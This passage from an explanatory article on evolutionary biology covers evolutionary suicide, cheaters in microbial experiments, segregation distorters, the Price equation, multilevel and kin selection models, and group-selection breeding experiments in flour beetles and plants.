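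Parvinen and Dieckmann apply this method to consumers that harvest a living resource. The resource cannot recover once it becomes too scarce, as happens when animals depend on company to breed. Biologists call this an Allee effect. Without consumers, the resource settles at a density of 1, and it dies out if it falls below 0.125. A consumer that harvests with intensity s multiplies at the rate

0.9sN − 0.1 − 6C,

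where N is the density of the resource and C the density of consumers. All consumers face the same N and C, so the one with the highest s always multiplies fastest. Solving the model's equations for several intensities gives the following densities.

| Harvesting intensity | Resource | Tipping point of the resource | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
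| 3 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 4.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0 | none | 0 |

At first, selection benefits the consumers as a group, and their number more than doubles as harvesting intensity rises from 1 to 3. After that, each increase depletes the resource so much that it supports fewer consumers, but a mutant that harvests more than its neighbours still spreads. The resource's density falls while its tipping point rises, and the two become equal at an intensity of about 4.28. A mutant that harvests slightly more can still invade, because there is food when it arrives. Once the mutant is common, the resource cannot hold steady at any density, so it collapses and the consumers starve.

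Just before the collapse, the consumer population is still about 60% of its peak. This is typical. The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg explains that a species that gradually declines until it vanishes is dying out by a different mechanism.

Selection can destroy a population only if the population's size drops suddenly at some trait value, so that a mutant whose trait would be fatal to the population can still spread while residents are numerous. If the population instead shrinks smoothly towards zero as its trait approaches a limit, the few members left near the limit hardly affect one another. A mutant beyond the limit cannot sustain itself in those conditions, so it does not spread, and evolution stops short of extinction.

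*Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* (Gyllenberg and Parvinen, 2001) identified exactly what must be true at the point of collapse. Earlier examples involved populations scattered over many patches, but Gyllenberg and Parvinen showed that evolutionary suicide can also happen in an undivided population. Their reasoning fails if members affect each other just as strongly when few are left, and Boldin and Kisdi (2016) analyse such an exception among pathogens.

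A harmful trait can spread without killing the group. If the resource in the harvesting model could regrow from any density, ever more intense harvesting would eventually make both resource and consumers scarce but would not eliminate either, though chance could still wipe out a very small population. Even where there is a tipping point, selection may stop before it. Parvinen and Dieckmann mention that harvesting may itself reduce survival or reproduction, in which case selection stops favouring more of it when the extra food no longer makes up for the loss. This may not happen at a safe distance from the tipping point. A second trait may also evolve in response, as when females evolve resistance to male harassment that would otherwise ruin the population.

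A trait can be fatal to a population even if it does not exploit anyone. In Parvinen and Dieckmann's other model, a member of a population with density x leaves sxe^(−x) offspring, where s is the member's growth rate. The x represents the difficulty of finding a mate when few others are around, and e^(−x) represents crowding. A member whose s is 10% higher leaves 10% more offspring whatever the others do, so selection keeps raising s.

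The population then swings more and more widely. When s reaches about 19.63, a population of 2 jumps to 10.6 in one generation, and crowding cuts it to 0.054 in the next, the density below which members find too few mates for the population to recover. At any higher s, the population dies out. A manager watching it would see larger fluctuations beforehand but no steady decline. A trait that helps its bearer in every situation can therefore still endanger the group.

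Selection may have caused some of the many extinctions in the fossil record, but Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that it is difficult to tell which.

### Cheaters in the laboratory

The best-known experiments use *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells exchange chemical signals and gather into a mound called a fruiting body. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* explains that only a small minority become tough, round spores, while the rest die or remain ordinary cells. Some mutants fail to make the necessary signals. By themselves they form few or no spores, but among normal cells they use their neighbours' signals and form more than their share of the spores.

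*Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites* (Fiegna and Velicer, 2003) tested how such mixtures fare over several rounds. *MyxoEE-2*, the laboratory's account of the project, describes the design. Each of three genetically different cheaters started as 1% of a population, with cooperators making up the other 99%. The mixtures went through five cycles of growth in rich broth followed by five days of starvation on agar plates. The populations were well mixed, so cooperators could not stay separate from cheaters.

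Within a single species and a single type of environment, the outcome depended on which cheater was mixed with the cooperators. Some cheaters and cooperators coexisted, because cheaters gain less when there are fewer cooperators to exploit. Other mixtures crashed when starvation left too few spores. In some of these, the cheaters died out and the cooperators recovered, while in others the entire population went extinct.

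According to *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs*, one recovery was unexpected because a new strain, named Phoenix, emerged from a cheater after a population crash. The cheater had picked up 14 mutations while evolving in rich liquid, where it had no need to form spores. A change to one letter of DNA restored that ability in Phoenix. Phoenix displaced the original cooperators, and its parent strain could not cheat on it.

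Phoenix shows that a group can regain a cooperative trait without competing against other groups. But the cheaters had to leave some survivors, and one of them had to have the right mutation. Forming spores is also only partly a sacrifice, because a starving cell among cheaters has no other cell's signals to use and so benefits from being able to complete the process itself.

In most laboratory experiments, cheaters can ruin a population but cannot wipe it out, because cells that run out of food stop growing and remain in the flask. Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, avoided this problem with a chemostat, a vessel that constantly receives fresh medium and loses an equal volume of culture. They ran 12 ml an hour through a 100 ml vessel, so a population had to double about every 5.8 hours to replace the cells that washed out.

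Lynn and colleagues grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on gelatin, which it must digest with enzymes it releases into the liquid. Two vessels contained only enzyme producers, and four contained both producers and mutants that made no enzymes. Over about eight days, the producer-only populations stayed dense, while the mixed populations collapsed. The mutants' share of the population changed differently from vessel to vessel, which the researchers attribute partly to new mutations that made some of the mutants even fitter.

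The chemostat meets the conditions for extinction unusually well, because the shared good is essential and the losses never stop. In both experiments, the researchers added the cheaters themselves, so the results show what cheaters can do once present, but not how often they arise or succeed in nature. The biologist Megan Frederickson told The Scientist, in *Cooperation and Cheating*, that cheaters do not undermine bacterial cooperation very often.

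### Genes that produce only sons

Selection can also act among the genes inside one animal. A gene on one of a pair of chromosomes normally has an even chance of reaching each offspring, but some genes, called segregation distorters, have a better chance. In *Evolving to Extinction*, on the site Read the Sequences, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a distorter on the Y chromosome of some mice. He says that males carrying it have only sons, who all inherit it.

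A male that carries the distorter passes his male sex chromosome to all his offspring, instead of the usual half. If carriers mate as often as other males, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers among males doubles every generation. Suppose one male in 1,000 carries the distorter at the start, each female bears four young, and the food supply limits the population to 10,000 females.

| Generation | Carriers among males | Females |
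|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 50.6% | 10,000 |
| 12 | 80.4% | about 6,500 |
| 14 | 94.3% | about 550 |
| 16 | 98.5% | 4 |
| 17 | 99.2% | 0 |

The shortage of females equally reduces every male's chance of mating, so it doesn't slow the distorter's spread. For ten generations, the number of females shows no sign of the coming collapse, but seven generations later no females are left.

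Selection among individuals can also work against a distorter. A gene on another chromosome that blocked the distorter would let males father daughters, who have far more offspring than the average male once females are scarce. Such a gene would spread fast, but it would have to appear before the last females were gone.

Yudkowsky mentions speculation that selection between groups keeps the distorter rare in mice. He adds that mice would probably evolve to extinction if they could fly and formed a single breeding population. This assumes that no gene blocking the distorter would appear in time.

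Yudkowsky's other examples follow the same logic. He imagines a "Frodo gene" whose bearer dies to save the entire species. The sacrifice saves both carriers and non-carriers, so the gene becomes rarer each time it works. If such threats keep coming, the gene disappears and the species soon dies out. He also imagines a sexual species that evolves perfect DNA copying. Most mutations are harmful, so the perfect copiers do better and take over, but the species later dies out in an ice age because it can no longer adapt. He thinks many species have probably evolved to extinction, but he did not know of a disease that anyone had observed doing so.

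### When competition among members is enough

The result for a shared good depends on equal sharing. Suppose instead that a cooperator keeps a fraction a of the benefit b it produces at cost c, and the whole group shares the rest. Cooperators and defectors gain equally from the shared part, so a cooperator's payoff exceeds a defector's by ab − c. If ab is greater than c, selection inside the group favours cooperation even without competition between groups.

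A cooperator may need to keep very little of what it produces, as yeast shows. Yeast cells feed on ordinary sugar by making an enzyme that splits it into simpler sugars just outside the cell membrane. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, report that about 99% of these simpler sugars drift away to other cells, leaving 1% for the cell that made them. By the simple formula, b would have to be more than 100 times c. But extra sugar helps a cell more when sugar is scarce. The 1% therefore gives producers an advantage over nonproducers when producers are rare, but when they are common, sugar is plentiful everywhere and the burden of making the enzyme leaves them at a disadvantage.

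Sanchez and Gore mixed producers with cheaters, which contribute nothing, and diluted each culture 667-fold every day. Cultures that started with too few cells died out. The others settled at about 8.6% producers, and their populations were only about 3% smaller than those made up entirely of producers. Competition among cells in well-mixed cultures had preserved a trait that the group needed.

However, the mixed populations were much more fragile. When the researchers diluted cultures 32,000-fold on a single day, all six populations of pure producers recovered and all six mixed ones died. When they permanently raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, all six pure populations survived, but only one of six mixed populations did. All six mixed populations survived when the same increase came in two steps ten days apart. New mutations are unlikely to make up for this fragility.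 *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* used a model based on the yeast system and found that populations with cheaters were extremely unlikely to adapt in time to a harmful change.

Suppose a group needs at least a share p* of cooperators to survive. Competition among its members is enough if cooperators leave more copies than defectors whenever their share is at or slightly above p*, by enough to outweigh copying errors and chance. This holds even if defectors do better when cooperators are more common. For a trait that varies by degree, such as harvesting, selection must also stop changing the trait before it reaches a tipping point. The yeast met the condition for a daily 667-fold dilution, because p* was then below 8.6%. A 32,000-fold dilution raised p* above that level, and the cells' private gain from making the enzyme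 had not kept enough producers for the population to survive.

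## Competition between groups and how its effects add up

Defectors can outbreed cooperators in every group and still become rarer overall if groups with more cooperators grow faster. Suppose group A has eight cooperators and two defectors, and group B has two cooperators and eight defectors. Every member starts with two offspring. As in the earlier example of a shared good, each cooperator then gives up c = 1 offspring and adds b = 5 to a pool that all members of its group share equally.

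| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Offspring of each cooperator | 5 | 2 | |
| Offspring of each defector | 6 | 3 | |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 40 of 52 | 4 of 28 | 44 of 80 |

The share of cooperators falls from 80% to 77% in group A and from 20% to 14% in group B. Across both groups combined, it rises from 50% to 55% because group A has almost twice as many offspring as group B.

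### The Price equation

George Price, who defined the ESS with Maynard Smith, also found an equation that separates the two effects. If the groups start at equal size and offspring inherit their parent's type, it reads

w̄ Δp = Cov(W, P) + E(W ΔP).

Here p is the share of cooperators in the whole population, P is their share in one group, and Δ means the change over one generation. W is the average number of offspring per member of a group, and w̄ is the same average for the whole population. The between-group term, Cov(W, P), is the mean over all groups of P's difference from its average times W's difference from its average. It is positive if the more cooperative groups have more offspring per member. The within-group term, E(W ΔP), is the mean over all groups of W times the change in P.

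In the example, W is 5.2 in group A and 2.8 in group B, and w̄ is 4. Group A's share of cooperators is 0.3 above average and its number of offspring is 1.2 above average, while group B is below average by the same amounts. The between-group term is therefore 0.3 × 1.2, or 0.36. The within-group term is the average of 5.2 × (40/52 − 0.8) for group A and 2.8 × (4/28 − 0.2) for group B, which both equal −0.16. The two terms add up to 0.20, and dividing by the mean fitness of 4 gives the observed rise of 0.05.

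For a good that each group shares equally among its members, the sum simplifies to bV_b − cV. V_b is the variance between groups, the average squared distance of a group's share of cooperators from the overall share. V is the total variance, p(1 − p). The share of cooperators grows if b/c is greater than V/V_b. If V is 0.25 and V_b is 0.09, the benefit must be more than about 2.8 times the cost.

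If the same 20 individuals form a single group, V_b is zero. Each member gets 2.5 from the pool, so cooperators have 3.5 offspring and defectors 4.5, and the share of cooperators falls from 50% to about 44%. Mean fitness is still 4, so the group is no worse off in this generation than the two groups combined were.

The share also falls to 44% if there are two groups but the pool benefits members of both equally. A country is in this position when it cuts a pollutant that spreads around the world. Having a rival group helps cooperators only if most of the benefit stays in the group that produces it.

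### Why the gain fades

If groups A and B keep growing separately under the same rules, cooperators make up 60% of the total population after two generations and 62% after three. Their share then falls to 54% after six generations and 48% after seven. By then, group A contains 99% of the population, and its share of cooperators has dropped from 80% to 49%. Selection between groups has almost no variation left to act on, while selection within group A continues.

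Cooperators can keep gaining only if something renews the differences between groups. For example, the groups may break up every generation and new ones form at random. Some new groups then have more cooperators than others by chance, and V_b averages V/n, where n is group size. Cooperators therefore spread only if b/c exceeds n, meaning that a cooperator's own share of what it contributes, b/n, exceeds c, what it gave up. With b at 5 and c at 1, the condition holds in groups of four but not in groups of ten. It also holds for the earlier group of four, with b at 12 and c at 2. Defectors take over that group if it is the only one, but cooperators spread if many such groups re-form at random.

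Groups can also stay together for several generations between mixings. In the haystack model, as Fog describes it in *Computer simulation of biological evolution in structured populations*, a few mice start a colony in each haystack, and their descendants stay there for a season. Altruists limit what they eat, so haystacks with many altruists send out more mice when the season ends and the whole population mixes. Because only a few mice start each colony, the colonies differ from one another more than large random groups would.

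Differences between groups also arise when a group splits. If a group of 20 with ten cooperators divides at random into two groups of ten, one typically gets six cooperators and the other four. V_b is then only 0.01, and the benefit would have to be 25 times the cost for cooperators to become more common in the next generation. Repeated splitting can increase these differences until some groups contain only cooperators and others only defectors. Migration reduces the differences.

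### How many groups it takes

*Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2006) derives a simple rule from a model with m groups of at most n members each. Members meet in pairs inside their group, and a cooperator adds b to its partner's payoff and loses c from its own. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and their offspring join the same group. When a birth pushes a group over its limit, usually one random member dies, but occasionally the group splits at random and another group dies to make room. Cooperative groups split more often because they have more births.

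Cooperation has the advantage in this model if

b/c > 1 + n/m.

Cooperators have the advantage if a single cooperator among defectors is more likely to have its descendants take over the whole population than a single defector among cooperators. The rule assumes that payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction, that nobody migrates, and that there are many large groups. It also assumes that groups split so rarely that one type has taken over each group before it splits.

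Under the rule, b must be more than 1.5 times c with 20 groups of up to ten members, and more than 21 times c with five groups of up to 100.

Adding up the advantages at each step shows where the rule comes from. To take over its own group, a cooperator's family has to grow from one member to n, which takes n − 1 steps. At each step a cooperator earns c + b/(n − 1) less than a defector. The extra b/(n − 1) arises because nobody meets itself, so a defector has one more cooperator among its possible partners. The total disadvantage is (n − 1)c + b. The resulting group of cooperators then has to replace the other m − 1 groups, and at each of these steps its members earn b − c more than members of a defector group. Cooperation comes out ahead if

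(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b,

which rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2) when there are more than two groups. For large m this is nearly the same as the simple rule, but for five groups of 100 it gives 34 instead of 21.

The simple rule cannot apply to a single group. With m = 1, it gives a threshold of 1 + n, which wrongly implies that cooperation in a lone group of ten needs only a benefit more than 11 times the cost. In the full inequality, the left side is zero when m = 1 and the right side is positive, so no benefit is large enough. Two groups are also too few in this model, because the inequality would then require b − c to exceed (n − 1)c + b, which is impossible.

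The number of rivals can also matter for a different reason. Cheikbossian (2021), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict over (local) public goods*, analysed contests between teams of two that form at random, so no team has descendants. Each player chooses how much effort to make, and both members of the winning team enjoy the prize. The evolving trait is how much players care about their teammate's payoff, and everyone can observe this trait and respond to it. Either altruism or spite towards the teammate can be evolutionarily stable, and altruism becomes more likely as the number of competing teams rises.

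### Group death and group splitting

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, cooperative groups split more often, but all groups are equally likely to die. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (Böttcher and Nagler, 2016) instead makes groups with lower average payoffs more likely to die. Each replacement of one group by another then favours cooperators twice, once through splitting and once through death, and the threshold becomes 1 + n/(2m − 3). For groups of up to 50 members, the benefit must exceed the following multiples of the cost.

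| Number of groups | Only splitting depends on payoff | Splitting and death depend on payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 27 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 6 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 51 | 17.7 |
| 2 | no benefit is enough | 51 |
| 1 | no benefit is enough | no benefit is enough |

Selective death helps most when there are few groups. If only one of many groups is cooperative, a random death will probably remove a group of defectors anyway. With only three groups, a random death could easily remove the cooperative one.

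Migration raises these thresholds steeply. With 27 groups and selective death, the threshold rises from 2.0 to about 7 if ten newborns migrate for each group split. A single defector that enters a cooperative group can take it over, and the converted group then produces defectors when it splits.

Selective death alone cannot sustain a population of groups. In the earlier example of 1,000 societies that never met, durable societies made up a growing share of the survivors, but almost two thirds of the original 1,000 disappeared. Surviving groups must split or send out founders to fill the gaps, and the new groups must resemble their parents. Under those conditions, differences in death rates can cause selection among groups even if every surviving group is equally likely to fill a gap.

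How many groups must die for this to work depends on how fast defectors take over cooperative groups. Suppose that in each generation, defectors take over each cooperative group with probability k, and each uncooperative group has an extra probability e of dying and being replaced by a copy of another group. If both probabilities are small, the uncooperative share of groups settles at k/e. This is mutation–selection balance again, with groups in place of individuals. If e is 5% and k is 1%, a fifth of the groups are uncooperative. If k is larger than e, cooperative groups vanish.

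Fog (2026), in *Simulation of group selection models*, used computer simulations to compare many mechanisms of group selection, including selective death, selective founding of new groups, and wars over territory. The paper reports that selection between groups can override selection among individuals only under very restrictive conditions, which social insects, some parasites and a few other species meet. In one mechanism that helped, a gene that makes members keep outsiders away spread first. A gene for altruism then spread where the first gene was common, because selfish immigrants could no longer get in.

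In the territory model, altruists fight for their group and egoists do not. Groups with more altruists conquer land, grow and split, and their daughter groups differ by chance. Fog got altruism to take over this way, but only with parameter values he calls unrealistic. He concludes that genetic selection between groups could not have produced human altruism or warfare by itself, and that norms, punishment, reputation and leadership must have been involved. His result concerns genes, but contests between human societies can also spread customs, which people can adopt much faster than they inherit genes.

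### When strong competition still falls short

*Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) treats competition between groups as a matter of degree. Its main model has infinitely many groups, each infinitely large. Selection within each group steadily reduces its share of cooperators, x, while groups with high average payoffs produce copies of themselves that replace other groups. The parameter λ measures the strength of this competition relative to selection within groups.

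Cooperation survives in the long run only if λ exceeds the threshold

λ* = θ × (a defector's advantage in a group of cooperators) / (the advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group).

The number θ measures how scarce highly cooperative groups are at the start. It is 1 if every value of x is equally common, and 2 if groups become steadily rarer as x approaches 100%, where there are none. In a game where a cooperator loses c to give its partner b, the threshold is θc/(b − c). If b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.25 when θ = 1 and 0.5 when θ = 2.

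Cooperation is still incomplete above the threshold. The long-run average payoff in this game is b − c − θc/λ, compared with b − c in a group made up entirely of cooperators. With the same numbers and θ = 1, the average is 0 at the threshold, 2 when λ is 0.5, and 3 when λ is 1. It approaches the maximum of 4 only as competition between groups grows without limit.

This model has no source of new differences between groups. It doesn't need one because the number of groups is infinite, so at any time some groups will have started close enough to full cooperation to have lost little of it. With a finite number of groups and no chance events, even the best group would eventually decline unless it had no defectors.

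A mixed group is sometimes better off than a group made up only of cooperators, for example because cooperators duplicate each other's work. Suppose two cooperators who meet get only 1 each, instead of 4. The average payoff in a group is then 4x − 3x². It peaks at 1.33 when two thirds of the members cooperate and is 1 when all of them do. Cooney and colleagues found that competition between groups, however strong, cannot raise the long-run average payoff above that of the all-cooperator group. As λ grows without limit, the groups end up with only one third cooperators, which also yields a payoff of 1.

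They call this effect the "shadow of lower-level selection". A group with the ideal mix cannot keep it, because its defectors keep gaining. Groups near full cooperation change most slowly and keep replenishing the population as other groups decline, so their payoff sets the limit. Selection on two levels does not always destroy a useful mixture, however. *Beneficial laggards* describes a game in which a group needs a certain amount of contribution, and cooperators and free riders can stably coexist.

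A population can also do better when cooperators contribute less, unless competition between groups is strong enough to sustain larger contributions. In another of Cooney and colleagues' games, a player who makes effort e with a partner who makes effort f gets (10 − e)f. A group does best if everyone makes an effort of 5, which gives each member 25. But if λ equals θ and defectors make no effort, cooperators who make an effort of 5 are at the threshold, and the long-run payoff is zero. If cooperators make an effort of 2.5 instead, others gain less by defecting, and the long-run payoff is 12.5.

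How members meet within groups can also change the threshold. If λ equals θ and members meet at random, b must be more than twice c. If a fifth of meetings are instead reserved for members of the same type, b must be more than about 1.7 times c. Without competition between groups, b would have to be more than five times c with the same share of reserved meetings.

But a network that helps cooperation in a single group does not always help when groups compete. Suppose members interact only with three fixed neighbours, who compete to fill a member's place when it dies. In a single group, cooperation can then succeed if b is more than three times c, whereas it never does if members meet at random. When competition between groups is strong (λ at four times θ), the same network slightly raises the ratio of b to c that cooperation needs, from 1.25 with random meetings to 1.32.

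*Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (Alexiou and Cooney, 2025) models groups that fight in pairs, where a copy of the winner replaces the loser. Alexiou and Cooney proved that every group ends up consisting only of defectors if these conflicts have too little influence. Their simulations suggest that the population's payoff still cannot exceed that of an all-cooperator group, even when the outcome of a conflict depends on both opponents.

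### Competing with the neighbours

In most of the models discussed so far, any group can replace any other, though in Fog's simulations groups take land from their neighbours or send founders to nearby sites. Real groups compete mostly with groups nearby, which often descend from the same ancestors. A cooperative group may therefore have strong, cooperative neighbours, and when it expands it replaces groups much like itself. Biologists call this the cancellation effect.

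Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, compared two versions of a model with groups arranged in a ring. Successful groups produce copies, which replace either a next-door group or a random group from anywhere in the ring. When copies can replace any group, the required ratio b/c is proportional to

(1 − r_s)/(1 + (n − 1)r_s),

where r_s is the relatedness between members of one group. When copies replace only neighbours, the bottom of the fraction becomes 1 + (n − 1)r_s − nr_1, where r_1 is the relatedness between members of adjacent groups. In a large ring of groups of ten, with r_s at 0.5 and r_1 at 0.2, this raises the required benefit by 57%. Local competition also makes members of the same group somewhat more related, but Akdeniz and van Veelen proved that this never fully makes up for the difference when there are more than three groups. Studies that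 measure only how much groups differ can therefore overestimate how easily cooperation evolves.

The June 2026 model in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* is even less favourable to cooperators. It has 1,000 groups arranged in a ring, each with about 100 members. Each member has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1 and plays a prisoner's dilemma within its group. Each group also plays a prisoner's dilemma against its two neighbours, using its members' average level. A group's payoff is 2.5 times its neighbours' average level, minus its own. So cooperation is a disadvantage both for members within a group and for groups competing with their neighbours.

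To replace a group, the computer first picks a group from the whole ring and then picks one of that group's neighbours. In one version, the first group splits and one of its halves replaces the neighbour. In the other, the first group dies and half of the neighbour replaces it. Either choice can depend on payoff or be random.

| Group from the whole ring | How it is chosen | Neighbour | How it is chosen | Can cooperation persist? |
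|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits | by high payoff | dies | at random | no |
| Splits | at random | dies | by low payoff | yes |
| Splits | by high payoff | dies | by low payoff | yes |
| Dies | by low payoff | splits | at random | no |
| Dies | at random | splits | by high payoff | yes |
| Dies | by low payoff | splits | by high payoff | yes |

For cooperation to persist, selection must act in the choice between neighbours, whether the chosen neighbour splits or dies. Selection in the choice from the whole ring is optional. Even in the cases marked "yes" in the table, cooperation persists only if selection inside groups is not too strong.

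The groups with the highest payoffs are usually surrounded by cooperative groups. If they replace a random neighbour, they mostly replace other cooperators, while groups of defectors spread at the borders. Cooperation then disappears, even without selection inside groups. Choosing between neighbours by payoff prevents this, because it lets cooperative groups expand where they meet less successful ones.

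Selection across the whole ring can reduce cooperation. When the group that dies is drawn from the whole ring, cooperation is highest if that group is chosen at random. When the group that splits is drawn from the whole ring, some preference for high payoffs helps if selection inside groups is relatively strong, but always picking the group with the highest payoff does not. Cooperation also rises when groups split more unevenly, because this creates larger differences between them. But uneven splitting could not restore cooperation when the neighbour that died was chosen at random.

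### Is this just kin selection?

Many biologists object that group selection is only another description of kin selection. In kin selection, a gene for helping spreads because those who receive the help tend to carry the same gene. Under Hamilton's rule, the gene spreads when rb > c, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the recipient's gain in reproduction, and c is the helper's loss.

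Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, shows that the two accounts match closely. The correlation between group members, which serves as r, equals V_b/V, the fraction of the total variance that lies between groups. In the example of groups A and B, r is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. If b is the benefit to the whole group, rb is 1.8, which is greater than the cost of 1. The condition rb > c is the same inequality as b/c > V/V_b, so the two accounts must agree about whether cooperators gain.

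In *Genic Selection and Adaptationism*, the psychologist John Tooby (2012) favours dropping the term "group selection" and complains that it has had too many conflicting meanings. He describes multilevel selection as one of several consistent ways to represent the same theories. He also wrote that nobody had yet clearly established a human genetic trait that selection opposed within groups but favoured between them.

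Others accept the mathematics but doubt that it identifies the causes of the change. Suppose fast runners have four offspring and slow ones two, whatever group they are in. If one group has eight fast runners out of ten and another has two, the Price equation gives a between-group term of 0.18 and a within-group term of 0.32. More than a third of the change counts as "between groups", although group membership has no effect on how many offspring anyone has. Hermida and Okasha's squirrel example raises the same problem.

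Another method, contextual analysis, separates the effect of an individual's own trait from the effect of the group it lives in. For the runners, it assigns no effect to the group. For the cooperators in groups A and B, it assigns 0.45 to living in a cooperative group and −0.25 to the individual's own cooperation. The total is 0.20, the same as 0.36 − 0.16.

Researchers also disagree about how far the equivalence extends. Traulsen and Nowak disputed that kin selection was the right interpretation of their model, and critics replied with a kin-selection analysis. *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* points out that this reply relied on strong assumptions, including weak selection. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies of group-selection models, of which 68 discussed equivalence in substance. Twelve affirmed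 it without qualification, three rejected it, and 53 took a position in between, for instance that the mathematics matches but the explanations differ. One person classified all the studies, so the exact numbers are less certain than the general pattern.

Robert Boyd and Sarah Mathew, replying to Pinker in the same Edge discussion as Tooby, compare groups to bodies. Genes inside a body sometimes work against each other, but biologists still explain the shape of the pelvis by how it helps the whole body walk. Boyd and Mathew argue that a termite mound's cooling system likewise makes sense only as something that serves the colony, despite conflicts among its members.

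### What the dispute changes

Even when the process is described as kin selection, helping the group does not spread in a single well-mixed group if it lowers the helper's own fitness. Relatedness (r) measures how much more genetically alike two individuals are than random members of the population. If the group is the whole population, groupmates are no more alike than random members, so r is zero.

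High relatedness cannot fully replace competition between groups either. In one of Frank's models, members divide their resources between competing with groupmates and producing things that help their group. Selection leads them to spend a fraction (1 − r)/(1 − r + rs) of their resources on competing with groupmates, where r is relatedness within the group and s is the frequency of competition between groups relative to competition within them.

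| Frequency of competition between groups (s) | Spent on internal competition, r = 0.5 | Spent on internal competition, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 53% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 92% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Groupmates must be identical (r = 1) for internal competition to stay at zero no matter how rarely groups compete. If such groups stop competing altogether, selection neither favours nor opposes productive behaviour, so whether it persists depends on how accurately it is copied.

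The kin-selection account does, however, draw attention to groups that have no name or border. A large society may have no rival and still contain families, towns or firms that differ in how often they survive and get copied. Selection among these groups can preserve sacrifices whose benefits stay within the group, but not those whose benefits spread evenly over the whole society, for the same reason that the share of cooperators fell when groups A and B shared one pool.

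The Price equation also clarifies when competition between groups is needed. If a goal puts its bearers at a disadvantage in every group, the within-group term is negative wherever members with and without the goal are both present. Selection can then make the goal more common only if the between-group term is positive. This holds whichever vocabulary one prefers. But the goal can persist without competing groups if something changes the payoffs so that bearers no longer do worse than their groupmates, or prevents members without the goal from appearing.

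Competition between groups has a different effect once payoffs have changed in this way. In one version of Alexiou and Cooney's model, a group made up mostly of cooperators resists defectors by itself and a group made up mostly of defectors resists cooperators, so without competition each group stays close to whichever state it has reached. Any amount of competition between groups, however weak, eventually leads cooperation to take over every group. In this model, competition is therefore not needed to maintain cooperation in a group that already has it, but it spreads cooperation to groups that do not.

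## Breeding experiments that select whole groups

Since the 1970s, biologists have tested selection between groups by imposing it on laboratory populations and farm animals. They control which groups found new ones, or how far members can migrate, and observe what evolves. They can create conditions that the models require but that may be rare in nature, such as isolated groups that die out completely when they fail.

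### Flour beetles

In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, Wade (1976) worked with a beetle that lives and breeds in flour. Each population started with 16 adults. After 37 days, Wade counted the adults and founded the next set of populations from the largest ones in one treatment and the smallest ones in another. In a control series, every population founded exactly one successor, so selection could act only among the beetles within each population.

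Populations in both treatments changed within three or four rounds. After nine rounds, or about 11 months, the line selected for large populations averaged 178 adults and the line selected for small ones averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. The control populations fell from more than 200 adults to about 50, a decline that Wade attributed to selection among individuals. Choosing the largest populations had therefore mainly prevented a decline rather than made populations larger than they were at the start.

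A property of the group decayed when only individuals competed and largely persisted when groups competed too, which is close to what people mean when they say that groups need rivals. However, the control populations were still alive at the end, so the experiment does not show that a group without rivals dies out.

Cannibalism is one reason selection within a population can reduce its size. Flour beetles eat the eggs and young of their own species. A beetle that does this gets food and removes competitors of its own offspring, but the population loses future adults.

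Yudkowsky's essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* also discusses cannibalism. It criticises biologists who believed before 1966 that predators restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Yudkowsky writes that when populations were selected for small size, the adult beetles evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of breeding less. Wade's tests also pointed to changes in fertility, development time and body weight, so cannibalism was only part of the explanation. But Yudkowsky is right that selecting groups for a result does not determine how their members produce it. If small populations survive famine better, selection between groups can favour a population of cannibals as much as a population of restrained breeders.

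### Why groups respond so strongly

Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, listed 12 laboratory studies of group selection in animals, plants and microbes. Every study found a significant response that was larger than the classical models would predict.

Part of the explanation is how new groups form. Many early models assumed that the survivors of selection mix before they form new groups, which erases most of the differences between groups. Wade kept the founders from each population together, so a new population resembled the one it came from and differences could build up over several rounds of selection.

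The models also left out most of the ways in which members affect one another. Goodnight had compared selection among groups with selection among individuals in thale cress, a small plant, grown in populations of 16. Each treatment had nine populations. To select among groups, he let the three populations with the largest average leaf area found the next nine. To select among individuals, he bred from the eight plants with the largest leaves in each population. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, leaf area responded to selection among populations but not among individual plants. This is probably because genes that give a plant larger leaves also make its neighbours' leaves smaller, so the offspring of the largest plants reduce one another's leaf growth, which cancels the gain.

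Goodnight found even stronger evidence in communities of two flour beetle species. In each of eight treatments, he selected whole communities for a higher or lower value of one of four traits: the population size of either species, or the number of its beetles that left. All four traits responded, but the differences between treatments disappeared when he separated the two species and measured each by itself.

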